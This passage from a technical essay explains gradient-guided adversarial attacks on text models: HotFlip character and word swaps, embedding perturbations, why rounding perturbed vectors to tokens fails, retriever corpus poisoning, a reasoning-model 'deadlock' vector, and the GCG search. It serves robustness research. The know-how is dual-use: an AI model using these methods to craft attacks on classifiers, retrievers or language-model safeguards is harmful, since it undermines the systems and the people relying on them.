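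HotFlip treats an insertion or a deletion as a series of flips, because either one shifts all the later characters of the word by one place. Adding up the estimates for N flips would favour these operations merely because they change more positions, so HotFlip divides the sum by √(2N), the length of the combined change in one-hot coordinates.

The attack could change up to 10% of an article's characters. On more than 90% of the articles, it made the classifier choose a wrong subject with at least 90% confidence. People's median accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.5% on the original articles to 85.7% on the altered ones. Character changes work so well partly because a small change in spelling can move a word a long way in the model's internal representation. After "Alps" became "llps", for example, the nearest word was "lips".

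The same calculation works for whole words, but swapping words usually changes the meaning. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues note that if "good" is replaced with "bad" in "this was a good movie", the classifier ought to change its answer. They therefore allow a swap only if the two words are the same part of speech and their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also exclude very common words, such as "the", and other forms of the same word.

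Under these rules, one or two swaps produced only 41 adversarial examples from a standard set of film reviews, or 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. In one, HotFlip replaced "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review. The rules exclude most of the vocabulary, including many harmless replacements, so the 2% isn't evidence that word-level classifiers are robust.

### Why the estimate fails over long distances

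HotFlip ranks swaps by the estimate alone, and in the toy example this leads to the wrong choice. The candidates for replacing "fine" are:

| Candidate | Distance from "fine" | Estimated change in S | True change in S | Estimate divided by distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| okay | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| dull | 1.41 | 3 | 2 | 2.12 |
| plot | 3.04 | 5.5 | −3.5 | 1.81 |
| film | 3.16 | −5 | −6 | −1.58 |

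Swapping in "plot", the word with the highest estimate, lowers S from −0.9 to −4.4. The probability of "unfavourable" falls from 29% to about 1%, so the classifier becomes more confident of the correct label. "Dull" has a lower estimate, but it raises S to 1.1 and flips the label.

The estimate ignores the −x² term, which reduces the slope as x grows. If we move a fraction t of the way from "fine" to "plot", S changes by 5.5t − 9t². It peaks at 0.84 above its starting value when t is 0.31, returns to that value by t = 0.61, and is 3.5 below it at "plot". The gradient correctly indicates that small steps toward "plot" increase S, but "plot" is too far away for the slope at "fine" to give a good estimate.

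Along a given line, the estimate grows in proportion to the distance and the error from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so the relative error grows with distance. But a short step can still have a large relative error. "Okay" is the nearest candidate, yet its true effect is only about half the estimate, because the vector towards it is almost perpendicular to the gradient, which makes the first-order effect small.

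*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) finds a similar structure inside language models. Attribution patching applies the same first-order estimate to a model's internal activations instead of its input embeddings. The paper splits the estimate's error into a dominant quadratic term, ½δᵀHδ, and a smaller cubic remainder, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. In the toy classifier, the quadratic term is the whole error, so adding it would make every estimate exact.

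A quadratic correction is less useful for choosing among thousands of words. Each candidate has its own δ, and computing Hδ for one candidate takes more work than a forward pass, which gives the true change. It is simpler to shortlist candidates by their estimates, run the model on each shortlisted text and keep the best one. The estimates then only have to place a good candidate near the top. In the example, a shortlist of two contains "plot" and "dull", and running both shows that "dull" is better.

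This check is especially important for the highest estimates, because the largest of many inaccurate estimates tends to be too high. Distant words add to the problem. The estimate is proportional to distance, so these words can get very high scores where the linear approximation is worst.

Dividing each estimate by the distance puts "dull" first, which happens to be correct here. But the result is the slope of S in the direction of the word, which doesn't account for curvature. "Plot" still scores more than four times as high as "okay". A word at (0.02, 0.01) would get the highest possible score, 2.24, although swapping to it would raise S by less than 0.05. The slope is the right measure for a short step towards a word, but a swap covers the whole distance.

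### A weighted sum of word directions

Sato and colleagues use these slopes to make embedding perturbations easier to read. An ordinary gradient perturbation can point anywhere in embedding space. Their method allows only combinations of directions towards nearby words:

1. For each word in the text, find the ten words with the nearest embeddings.
2. Take the vector from the current word to each neighbour and divide it by its length. This gives ten unit directions d₁ to d₁₀.
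3. Compute g · dₖ for each direction. This is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight on that direction.
4. Scale all these values for the whole text by one common factor, so that together they form a vector of length ε. The scaled values are the weights αₖ.
5. Add the sum of αₖdₖ to the word's embedding.

The method could use directions towards every word in the vocabulary. Sato and colleagues use only the ten nearest neighbours to save computation, because they consider distant words almost unrelated to the current one.

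Suppose we perturb only "fine", using ε = 0.5 and the word's three nearest neighbours. The slopes are 2.12 for "dull", 1.81 for "plot" and 0.40 for "okay", and scaling them gives weights of 0.377, 0.321 and 0.071. The weighted sum is (0.626, 0.157), which raises S to 0.12 and flips the label.

This perturbation doesn't turn "fine" into any of the three words. "Dull" has the largest weight, but the new vector is 0.92 away from "dull" and about 0.64 away from both "fine" and "okay". To land exactly on "dull", that direction would need a weight of 1.41, the full distance, and the other contributions would have to be zero or cancel out. Since the weights follow the slopes, several words usually contribute at once.

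Weights can also be negative. If we add "film" as a fourth neighbour, its slope is −1.58, so the method pushes "fine" away from it. Moving away from a word does not correspond to substituting one word for another. The weights are still easier to interpret than raw coordinates because each belongs to a named word, but reading only the largest weight ignores the rest of the perturbation.

Sato and colleagues use ε = 5 for ordinary gradient perturbations, where it limits the length of the perturbation, and ε = 15 for their own method, where it limits the length of the vector of weights on the directions. In the example, a weight vector of length 0.5 produced a perturbation of length 0.64 because the directions partly overlap. Ten identical directions could make the perturbation √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the weight vector, and opposing directions could make it much shorter.

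The restriction also means that a perturbation of a given size raises the loss less. The estimated rise is ε times the length of the list of slopes. With 256 coordinates per word and ten directions unrelated to the gradient, that list would typically be √(10/256), or about 0.2, times as long as the gradient. A restricted perturbation with ε = 15 would then produce about 60% of the estimated rise of an unrestricted one with ε = 5. Real neighbours may line up better with the gradient than this, but the rough calculation may explain why the restricted method needs a larger ε.

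### What the restriction does to accuracy

Sato and colleagues trained classifiers on perturbed embeddings and measured the error rate on unaltered texts. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews with 25,000 test items, they report:

| Perturbation during training | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.05% |
| Random | 6.74% |
| Towards randomly chosen neighbours | 6.69% |
| Towards the single best neighbour | 6.64% |
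| Gradient, unrestricted | 6.12% |
| Weighted sum of word directions | 6.08% |

They had expected the restriction to lower accuracy somewhat, but it didn't. The gap between 6.12% and 6.08% is only ten reviews, so it isn't evidence that the restriction helps. The gap between either method and no perturbation is more than 200 reviews.

The results on four other datasets are less uniform:

| Dataset | Test items | No perturbation | Unrestricted | Restricted |
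|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elec (product reviews) | 25,000 | 6.24% | 5.94% | 5.58% |
| RCV1 (news) | 49,838 | 12.01% | 10.93% | 10.07% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 1,066 | 17.36% | 15.84% | 14.24% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 70,000 | 0.94% | 0.92% | 0.99% |

The largest improvement from the restriction, on Rotten Tomatoes, amounts to 17 reviews in a small test set. The improvement on RCV1 is better supported because it covers more than 400 articles. On DBpedia, the restricted method misclassified about 35 more of the 70,000 entries than training without perturbation. In a separate task, finding grammatical errors, the restricted and unrestricted methods scored almost the same (42.26 and 42.28, where higher is better).

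These numbers measure how useful the perturbations are for training, not how much they damage a finished model or how well the trained models resist altered text.

The 6.64% for the single best neighbour is the most relevant result here, because perturbing towards one word is the closest of these methods to substituting a real word. That method did hardly better than random noise, while the weighted sum, which corresponds to no single word, did much better. Most of the benefit may come from mixing directions. But Sato and colleagues don't say how long the single-word perturbations were, and an unsuitable length could also explain the result.

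### One direction per word

Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, move each word towards at most one neighbour and leave most words alone. Their method starts from an ordinary gradient perturbation and changes it as follows:

1. For each word, compare the perturbation r with the unit directions towards the 15 nearest neighbours, and choose the direction u with the largest r · u.
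2. Replace r with its component along that direction, (r · u)u.
3. Keep this component only for the quarter of the words with the largest perturbations, and set the others to zero.

Since r points along the gradient, step 1 chooses the neighbour with the largest slope, which is the quantity Sato and colleagues turn into a weight. For "fine", that neighbour is again "dull".

As before, a shared budget of 0.5 moves "fine" ten times as far as "film", so only "fine" moves if we keep half the words instead of a quarter. The component of its perturbation along the direction to "dull" is (0.334, 0.334), with length 0.472. Adding this component raises S to −0.01, just short of an error. The perturbation is too small because the projection shortens it and the method drops the contribution from "film". Stretching the same vector back to length 0.5 would raise S to 0.04, so a perturbation in this direction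 can cause an error.

The published description is inconsistent in two places. The pseudocode divides each word's gradient by its own length, which would make all the initial perturbations equally long and leave nothing to rank. An equation in the text avoids this problem by dividing by the length of the gradient for the whole example. One passage also describes removing the smallest quarter of the perturbations at the chosen setting, while the pseudocode keeps only the largest quarter.

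On IMDB, this method had an error rate of 6.46%, compared with 6.42% for both the unrestricted method and the weighted sum. The difference is again about ten reviews. So moving each word in a single direction can work nearly as well as mixing directions, despite the earlier 6.64% result. Barham and Feizi chose their budget of 25 by searching over settings, which makes it more likely that perturbation length explains the earlier result. They kept the best of at least five evaluations for each model, so small differences mean little.

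They also measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable. The original reviews had a perplexity of 117.9. Perturbing them raised it to 122.5 with the unrestricted method, 123.9 with the weighted sum and 119.0 with the single-direction method. Barham and Feizi take the smallest increase, from their single-direction method, as a sign that its perturbed reviews are more realistic. But that method alters only a quarter of the words, and its increase of 1.1 is about a quarter of the unrestricted method's 4.6. Altering fewer words could therefore explain the whole improvement, and they don't test this separately from the choice of direction.

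Barham and Feizi conclude that more realistic perturbations are better for training. Their table doesn't support this, since the method with the lowest perplexity has a slightly higher error rate than the other two. They do report that leaving more words unperturbed improved their own method's accuracy.

A perturbation can point at a word without reaching it. In the example, the perturbed vector is a third of the way from "fine" to "dull", and the nearest word is still "fine". Barham and Feizi also find that, with the best settings for all three methods, the perturbed vectors usually remain closer to the original word than to any other. Writing such a perturbation as "fine → dull" describes only the perturbation's direction, because the classifier never processes the text "dull film". Running that text is a separate test and can give a different result. For instance, moving a third of the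 way towards "plot" raises S by more than 0.8, but substituting the word itself lowers S by 3.5.

### Swaps that change the right answer

"Dull film" isn't an adversarial example, because swapping "fine" for "dull" changes the right answer as well as the classifier's label. The most prominent illustration in Sato and colleagues' paper has the same problem. For a positive review, their method gave a large weight to the direction from "better" to "worse", which shows that the classifier responds to a word it should respond to. If the swap makes the review negative, the classifier should answer "negative".

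Their illustration for grammatical errors is similar. The sentence has "practise" where it should have "play", and the method points from "practise" to "play". This replacement would correct the error, so the model should then stop reporting it.

Limiting the candidates to nearby words doesn't prevent this. Words with opposite meanings often appear in similar sentences, so training can give them similar embeddings. "Worse" was evidently among the ten nearest neighbours of "better".

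Sato and colleagues present four genuine adversarial texts. They make each one by finding the word with the largest perturbation and replacing it with the neighbour that best matches the perturbation. In one case, changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" switched the prediction for a negative review to positive. In another, replacing "choose" with "choosing" left a sentence ungrammatical, but the model no longer marked the error. They don't report a success rate, so we can't tell how often a direction leads to a working substitution.

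Barham and Feizi say that their method rarely reverses the true label, but they give no count. For future work, they propose adding a language model that estimates how likely a text is given its label. The perturbation would then have to lower the classifier's confidence while keeping the text plausible for the original class. This would discourage "worse" in a positive review, provided the language model had learned how positive and negative reviews differ better than the classifier had.

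In the toy example, no single word swap produces an adversarial text. "Okay film" keeps the meaning but raises S only to −0.79, and "fine plot" raises it to −0.35. Changing both words to get "okay plot" raises it only to −0.24. The classifier is vulnerable to an embedding perturbation of length 0.488, but none of these harmless texts makes it fail.

### How well the estimates predict real changes

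*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared the gradient's ranking of word swaps with the true ranking in dense retrievers, which are models that convert texts into vectors for search. The gradient's first choice was the best swap 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. A random choice from a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens would almost never be among the ten best, so the gradient's estimate is very informative, even though its first choice is usually not the best swap.

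Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much it helps to check more candidates. They chose 30% of the positions in each text at random and allowed a replacement only if it raised GPT-2's loss. The average results were:

| Replacement | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.92 |
| Random token | 8.52 |
| Highest estimate only | 8.91 |
| Best of the 50 highest estimates | 11.03 |
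| Best of the 100 highest estimates | 11.65 |

Choosing the token with the highest estimate did only slightly better than choosing a random token, while checking 50 candidates did much better. The comparison with random tokens is imperfect because they were placed at the positions where the 50-candidate version accepted swaps, and the one-candidate version may have changed fewer tokens. The gain per additional candidate fell from 0.22 for the first few to 0.01 between 50 and 100.

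These results show that running the model on several candidates helps, but they don't show how much the gradient contributed to the shortlist. The random control tries only one token per position. Choosing the best of 50 random tokens would also raise the loss above 8.52, and without that comparison we can't tell how much of the gain came from the gradient and how much from the extra attempts.

The task is also unfavourable to the estimate. Chan and colleagues' loss measures how well the model predicts every token of the altered text, including the replacements. A very unlikely token raises the loss because the model fails to predict it, and the gradient with respect to the input embedding doesn't capture that effect. A classifier's loss doesn't include this effect. The 50-candidate method still outperformed single random tokens on newer models, reaching a loss of 9.80 on Qwen2.5-1.5B, against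 8.61 for random tokens.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) tested the estimate on a harmless search problem in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for short prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that tends to respond to a particular kind of text. At each stage, they sampled swaps from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates and recorded which swaps increased the activation.

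Among these 1,024 ranks, a better rank barely raised the chance that a swap helped, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. The estimate can still be useful, because these ranks cover less than half a percent of Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, those with better estimates yielded more improvements.

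They also found a systematic error. When the candidates came from the model's own predictions instead of the gradient, many helpful swaps had some of the worst estimates in the vocabulary. The tokens with the worst ranks were mostly punctuation and formatting marks. A shortlist would have to cover nearly the whole vocabulary to recover these swaps. Some of the features respond to just one token, which probably makes this task harder for a linear estimate than classifying reviews is.

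Evidence from other uses of first-order estimates also suggests that step size is a limit. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) changed the weights of Qwen3-4B along the gradient and compared the predicted and actual changes in a token's logit. The predictions were accurate up to a step size of 0.01 but inaccurate at 0.1. These numbers are for weight changes and don't apply to embeddings. Word swaps also can't be made smaller at will, as weight changes can, because the embedding table fixes the distances between words.

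For internal activations, the accuracy of the estimates varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions, and found almost no correlation between the estimated and true effects (r = 0.089). One type of perturbation had the largest positive estimated effect, but its true effect was negative, as with "plot".

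The errors may also be concentrated in a few places. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and used a few exact measurements to correct the estimates. Shortlisting words also relies on exact measurements, but only for the candidates with the highest estimates, so it can't correct estimates that are wrongly low, such as those for punctuation in Gemma.

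## Why a perturbed vector rarely becomes a word

The perturbation (0.447, 0.224) makes the classifier label "fine film" unfavourable, but someone who can only type text needs a word that does the same. The obvious approach is to round the perturbed vector to the nearest token embedding. This vector is 0.50 from "fine", 0.64 from "okay" and 0.95 from "dull", so rounding returns it to "fine". S drops from 0.018 back to −0.9, and the classifier labels the phrase correctly again.

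A larger perturbation can fail in a different way. Shifting "fine" by (0.8, 0) gives S = 0.06, which is also an error. The shifted vector now rounds to "okay", which is 0.64 away, instead of "fine", which is 0.80 away. But S for "okay film" is −0.79, so the classifier gets that text right and the perturbation's effect is lost.

If we instead keep moving in the gradient direction, (2, 1), rounding gives "dull" once the perturbation is longer than 0.745. The classifier's answer stays "unfavourable", but that is correct for "dull film". Rounding a perturbation of the first word can't produce an adversarial text in this example, because no single word swap does.

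### How far a vector must move to become another word

Asghar, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *$d_X$-Privacy for Text and the Curse of Dimensionality*, give a condition for when rounding restores the original word. Let w be the word's embedding, r the perturbation and x the embedding of some other word. The perturbed vector is closer to w than to x as long as

r · (x − w)/‖x − w‖ < ½‖x − w‖

The left side is the component of r in the direction of x, and the right side is half the distance between the two words. If the condition holds for every other word in the vocabulary, rounding returns the original word.

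A perturbation shorter than half the distance to the nearest word always rounds back to the original word. Longer ones often do too, because they don't point straight at another word. Our perturbation has length 0.5, the full distance from "fine" to "okay", but its component towards "okay" is only 0.089, and it would need 0.25 to pass the halfway point. Its component towards "dull" is 0.474, which is also short of the halfway point, at 0.707.

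Asghar and colleagues study a privacy technique that disguises the words of a sensitive text by adding random noise to their vectors and rounding the result. One would expect moderate noise to turn many words into close synonyms. Instead, at every noise level, the technique almost always returned either the original word or a completely dissimilar one. In a sample medical note, "diagnosed" and "therapy" stayed the same, while "depression" became "evanston". (There were exceptions, such as "oak" becoming "poplar".)

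The explanation is in the distances. Asghar and colleagues averaged over 5,000 random words from each of several sets of word vectors:

| Word vectors | Coordinates | Distance to nearest word | Component needed to pass halfway | Component that puts the 101st neighbour ahead of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe-Twitter | 25 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 0.69 |
| GloVe-Twitter | 200 | 5.42 | 2.71 | 0.68 |
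| GloVe-Wiki | 300 | 5.79 | 2.90 | 1.00 |
| Word2Vec | 300 | 1.53 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| fastText | 300 | 2.99 | 1.49 | 0.91 |

In the GloVe-Wiki vectors, a word's nearest neighbour is far away, but the next hundred are hardly any further. Noise needs a component of 2.90 towards the nearest neighbour to bring the perturbed vector closer to that neighbour than to the original word. Random noise that strong has components of similar size in other directions, and a component of 1.00 in the wrong direction is enough to make the 101st neighbour closer than the first. Because the vocabulary has 400,000 words, the word closest to the perturbed vector is usually a distant neighbour of the original.

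These vectors come from older methods that assign one vector to each word, so the exact distances don't carry over to a large language model's tokens. An adversarial perturbation isn't random, but the gradient step isn't chosen to land on a word's vector.

### Token embeddings in large language models

Embeddings in current language models are also far apart relative to their length, and each token has only a few close neighbors. *LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight models and found that more than 94% of token pairs are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine between −0.1 and 0.1. Two perpendicular embeddings of equal length are 1.41 times that length apart.

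Jia and colleagues built a model that generates text by removing noise from embeddings, so they needed to know how much noise hides a token. They added random noise to a token's embedding, then ranked tokens by the cosine between their embeddings and the noisy vector. For half the tokens, the original token still ranked first when the noise was about 14 times as long as the embedding.

This figure follows from the number of dimensions. With 4,096 coordinates, random noise typically has 1/64 of its length along any given direction. Among about 130,000 other tokens, the one best aligned with the noise gets a component about 4.44 times the typical size. The noise therefore has to be about 64/4.44, or 14.4, times as long as the embedding before another token matches the perturbed vector as well as the original does, which is close to the measured value of 14.2.

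A perturbation aimed straight at another token can be far shorter than random noise and still pass the halfway point between the two embeddings. If the embeddings are perpendicular and equally long, it passes that point at 0.71 times their length, about a twentieth of what random noise needs. An adversarial perturbation needs a length between these two extremes, depending on how closely it lines up with the direction to some token.

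Some tokens are much closer together than most. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) plots the distances between vocabulary vectors in five model families. In Pythia and OPT the distances cluster in a narrow range, but in Llama and OLMo they extend down to zero, so some tokens have almost the same embedding. A tiny perturbation can turn one of these tokens into another. This is unlikely to help an attacker, since swapping two nearly identical vectors should hardly change the output.

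### What counts as nearest

The result of rounding also depends on how we measure closeness. For the perturbed vector (0.447, 0.224), the three common rules choose three different words:

| Rule | Word chosen |
|---|---|
| Smallest distance | fine |
| Largest cosine | dull |
| Largest dot product | plot |

Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it excludes "fine", whose embedding is at the origin and has no direction. The dot product favours long embeddings such as that of "plot". Even without a perturbation, it would turn "okay" into "plot", because the embedding of "okay" has a dot product of 0.25 with itself and 1.1 with that of "plot".

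Ranking words by distance has its own bias towards short embeddings. If we shrink the vector for "film" to 40% of its length, it becomes (−0.4, −1.2). The nearest word by distance is then "okay", although the vector still points in the same direction as "film". To avoid this effect, Jia and colleagues rank tokens by cosine, since the standard way of adding noise to an embedding also shrinks the original vector.

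None of the three rules uses the loss. Each picks a word whose vector resembles the perturbed one, but that word may not have the same effect on the output.

### An optimised vector that lost its effect

*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* contains the most detailed test of rounding. It describes a single vector optimised to keep a reasoning model from finishing its answer when the vector is placed before a maths problem. The vector worked well when fed directly to the model, but replacing it with the nearest token embedding typically returned the loss to its level before optimisation.

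To test whether the vector was fragile, they trained two such vectors from different random starts on R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model, and measured the loss at points on the straight line between them. The loss stayed low at and around both ends, so small shifts did no harm. They then rounded each point to its nearest token, and the loss was high everywhere, even at the two ends. They take this as evidence that rounding often moves a vector too far for it to keep working.

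The researchers tried to train the vector to tolerate larger shifts by adding Gaussian noise to it at every training step, with a standard deviation of up to 0.2 per coordinate. The values in the model's embedding table have a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the strongest noise was roughly ten times as long as a typical embedding. Training still succeeded, but rounding destroyed the effect at every noise level.

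A vector can withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when rounded, so its tolerance to noise is weak evidence that it will tolerate rounding. Noise with σ = 0.2 is spread over thousands of coordinates, so it moves the vector by only about 0.2 along any one direction. Rounding can move the vector much further along the direction that matters. In the "fine film" example, the rounding error is (−0.447, −0.224), the exact reverse of the adversarial perturbation.

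The noise may even have made rounding harder. The optimisation puts no limit on the vector's length, and a longer vector is less affected by noise of a fixed size. Training with strong noise could therefore have pushed the vector further from every token. The published results don't include the vectors' lengths, which would show whether this happened.

The researchers suspected that rounding only at the end lets the vector drift too far from any token, so they also tried rounding it every 300 steps and continuing training. The loss jumped each time they rounded and fell afterwards, but the jumps didn't get smaller. Measuring closeness by the L1 norm or the cosine didn't help, nor did reducing the number of dimensions before rounding. With ten vectors instead of one, the loss recovered faster after each rounding, but large jumps remained.

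These results cover only one objective. The rounding experiments mainly used one model, and the measurements after rounding used ten test problems. The experiments also tested only the nearest token under each measure, so another token, or a sequence of several, might still produce the effect. Methods that keep track of real tokens throughout the search avoid rounding at the end.

### How much a vector can specify

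A vector can also carry far more information than a token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A vector with 1,024 coordinates of 16 bits each has 16,384 bits. An attacker would need about 1,050 tokens to have as many options as one such vector provides.

In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) tried to make models produce random sequences of tokens, to test whether a model responds to all these possibilities. He perturbed the vectors of the first few tokens in a random text, directly after the embedding layer, and optimised the perturbation for 300 steps. He then measured the longest target sequence that a given number of perturbed positions could control, meaning the length at which the model gets half of the target tokens right.

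This length grew almost in proportion to the number of perturbed positions. On Pythia-1.4B, one position controlled 124 output tokens, two controlled 262, four controlled 511 and eight controlled 910. Fort writes the relation as

t = κa

where a is the number of perturbed positions, t is the length of the target sequence, and κ is a constant for each model. Perturbing only a fraction of the coordinates reduces t by about the same fraction.

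If a vector has d coordinates of p bits each and the vocabulary has V tokens, the attacker controls dp bits for every κ log₂ V bits of output. The ratio χ = dp/(κ log₂ V) is the number of input bits needed for each bit of output:

| Model | Coordinates (d) | Output tokens per position (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
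| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort describes the ratio as remarkably stable, between about 16 and 25. The Pythia models fall within that range, but the other three models are above it, and Phi-1 needs about twice as many bits as the highest Pythia model. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of coordinates but very different values of κ, so the number of coordinates alone doesn't determine κ.

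Fort doesn't state any limit on the size of the perturbations in these experiments, and in an example he prints, one coordinate changes by more than 8. The results therefore don't show that a small perturbation has this much control.

Fort also tested real tokens on Pythia-70M. He replaced the first tokens of a 40-token text one at a time, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the best token. Forcing one chosen output token required replacing 11.7 tokens, forcing two required 16.7 and forcing four required 33.4. He summarises this as about 8 input tokens per output token. A single perturbed vector controls 24 output tokens, about 200 times as many as a single replaced token. A search that fixes one token at a time can miss good combinations, so the real gap may be somewhat smaller.

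A vector in this model has 8,192 bits and a token has 15.6, so the bit counts alone would suggest a gap of about 520-fold. Tokens are more effective per bit than vectors, needing 8.3 input bits per output bit instead of 21.7. Fort points out that the model learned to process tokens, not arbitrary vectors. He also suspects that it doesn't use all 16 bits of each coordinate. If it used only about 6, the two ratios would be equal.

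For long outputs, this difference in capacity means rounding must nearly always fail. In one of Fort's examples, a single perturbed vector made a model recite a 40-token passage of poetry. With the rest of the input fixed, replacing that vector with a token can lead to at most 50,000 continuations, one per token. There are 50,000⁴⁰ sequences of 40 tokens, so for almost all of them, no token would produce them.

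Rounding fails for the film review because it picks a word by its position in embedding space, and the new word also has to keep the review's meaning. Capacity isn't the limit, since choosing between two labels takes one bit and a token can carry 15.6. The word "dull" flips the label easily. The vector that kept the reasoning model from finishing is probably closer to the film review case, since its objective was a general tendency and not an exact sequence of words.

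### Vectors that read as unrelated text

When a perturbed vector does round to a different word, that word can be a misleading description of what the vector does. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) shows this for continuous prompts, which are sequences of vectors that a developer places before the input and trains to make a fixed model perform a task. The experiments used GPT-2 Large on five kinds of text classification.

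For each task, they trained the vectors to do two things at once. The vectors had to classify texts correctly, and they had to stay close to the embeddings of a chosen text that had nothing to do with the task. There were 62 such texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection. A penalty on the squared distance to the chosen text's embeddings kept the vectors nearby. The average results were:

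| Task | Accuracy without the restriction | Accuracy when close to unrelated text | Overlap of the rounded text with the chosen text (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, five classes | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer to a question | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

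The restriction lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. With one set of vectors that rounded exactly to a line of computer code, the model sorted film reviews into five classes as well as it did with unrestricted vectors. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average compared with unrestricted vectors, whether the restricted vectors rounded to a correct description of their task or to irrelevant text.

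Khashabi and colleagues say this happens because infinitely many vectors round to the same token. These vectors fill a region of embedding space, and a deep network can respond very differently to points within it. In the toy example, the region around "fine" contains both (0, 0), which gives the right label, and (0.447, 0.224), which gives the wrong one. Larger versions of GPT-2 lost less accuracy under the restriction. But with texts of only four tokens, the vectors often failed to round to the chosen text, and the overlap fell below 60%.

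The regions in these experiments were unusually large because Khashabi and colleagues rounded each vector to the token with which it had the largest dot product. Making a vector ten times as long doesn't change which token that is, so a vector can be far from a token and still round to it. They prove that infinitely many vectors also round to each token when rounding uses an ordinary distance, but this doesn't guarantee that those vectors perform the task equally well.

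The rounded words may also carry some information. Where the rounded text differed from the chosen text, the unexpected word sometimes suited the task. In two printed examples for film reviews, the word "terrible" appeared in a sentence or line of code where it didn't belong. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that an unexpected word can be a clue to the task even when the text as a whole is irrelevant.

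The nearest words are still poor evidence of what a vector does. Khashabi and colleagues warn that a company could sell vectors that rank job applicants unfairly and show customers only the harmless text nearest to those vectors. To learn what a vector does, one has to run the model with the vector itself, on inputs that would reveal the suspected behaviour.

The same problem affects attempts to find useful text by optimising vectors. If a search scores the vector on how well it performs a task but scores the rounded text only on how natural it sounds, both scores can be high even though the text doesn't perform the task when someone types it in. The search also has to score how well the rounded text performs the task.

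### Tokens that change when the text is read again

Even if rounding produces a suitable sequence of tokens from the model's vocabulary, an attacker who can only submit text may be unable to get that sequence into the model. The attacker must convert the tokens to characters, and the tokenizer may then divide those characters into different tokens.

Suppose a byte-pair vocabulary has merged "f" and "i" into "fi", "l" and "m" into "lm", and then "fi" and "lm" into "film". All three are tokens, each with its own embedding. Rounding two neighbouring vectors might give "fi" followed by "lm". Written out, these make "film", which the tokenizer reads as a single token. The model then receives one vector where the attacker had planned two, and that vector may resemble neither of them. The input is also one token shorter, so every later token moves one position earlier.

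A new token can also merge with text that the attacker didn't intend to change. If rounding places "re" directly before "fine", the text becomes "refine". If the vocabulary contains "refine", the tokenizer may encode it as one token, which removes the embedding of "fine" from the input. Spaces cause similar problems because many vocabularies have separate tokens for a word with and without a leading space.

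The check is to convert the tokens to text, tokenise the text again, and compare the two sequences. A sequence that changes may still be useful, but its effect has to be measured again with the new tokens. Someone who can send token numbers straight to the model doesn't face this restriction. Anyone limited to typing text can't produce some token sequences, so typed text carries slightly less than 15.6 bits per token.

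## Searches that use gradients and end in text

Rounding often fails because the search optimises a vector first and looks for a token with the same effect only afterwards. Three kinds of search avoid this order or soften it:

| Search | What it optimises | When it commits to tokens | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping tokens | The text itself | At every step | No single swap improves the text, but a better text exists |
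| Mixing tokens | A probability for every token at each position | Usually at the end | The best mixture matches no token |
| Decoding with a word predictor | A perturbation of the embeddings | It decodes a text at every step but continues from the perturbed vectors | The decoded text loses the effect or changes the meaning |

### Swapping one token at a time

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, always works with real text. As Cardoso and colleagues describe it, each step starts with a backward pass that gives swap scores for the whole vocabulary. GCG then randomly draws a batch of single-token swaps from those with the best scores, runs the model on each resulting text, and keeps the best one. A misleading swap score therefore wastes a forward pass but doesn't determine which swap GCG keeps.

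Suppose we run this search on "fine film" and allow every word in the table except "dull", which would change the right answer. Replacing "fine" with "plot" again has the highest swap score, but running the classifier rules it out. The search instead replaces "film" with "plot", giving "fine plot". The next step finds "okay plot", with S at −0.24, and no further swap helps. Four words in two positions make 16 texts, and "okay plot" has the highest S of these, but the classifier still labels it correctly.

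Most of the computation goes into testing candidates. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, test 128 candidates per step and count a backward pass as two forward passes. One step then takes as much computation as 131 forward passes, three of which are for the gradient.

Cardoso and colleagues compared several searches for short prompts that activate a chosen feature of Gemma 2 2B. Their 486 features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at a time. A run took about 80 seconds on one GPU.

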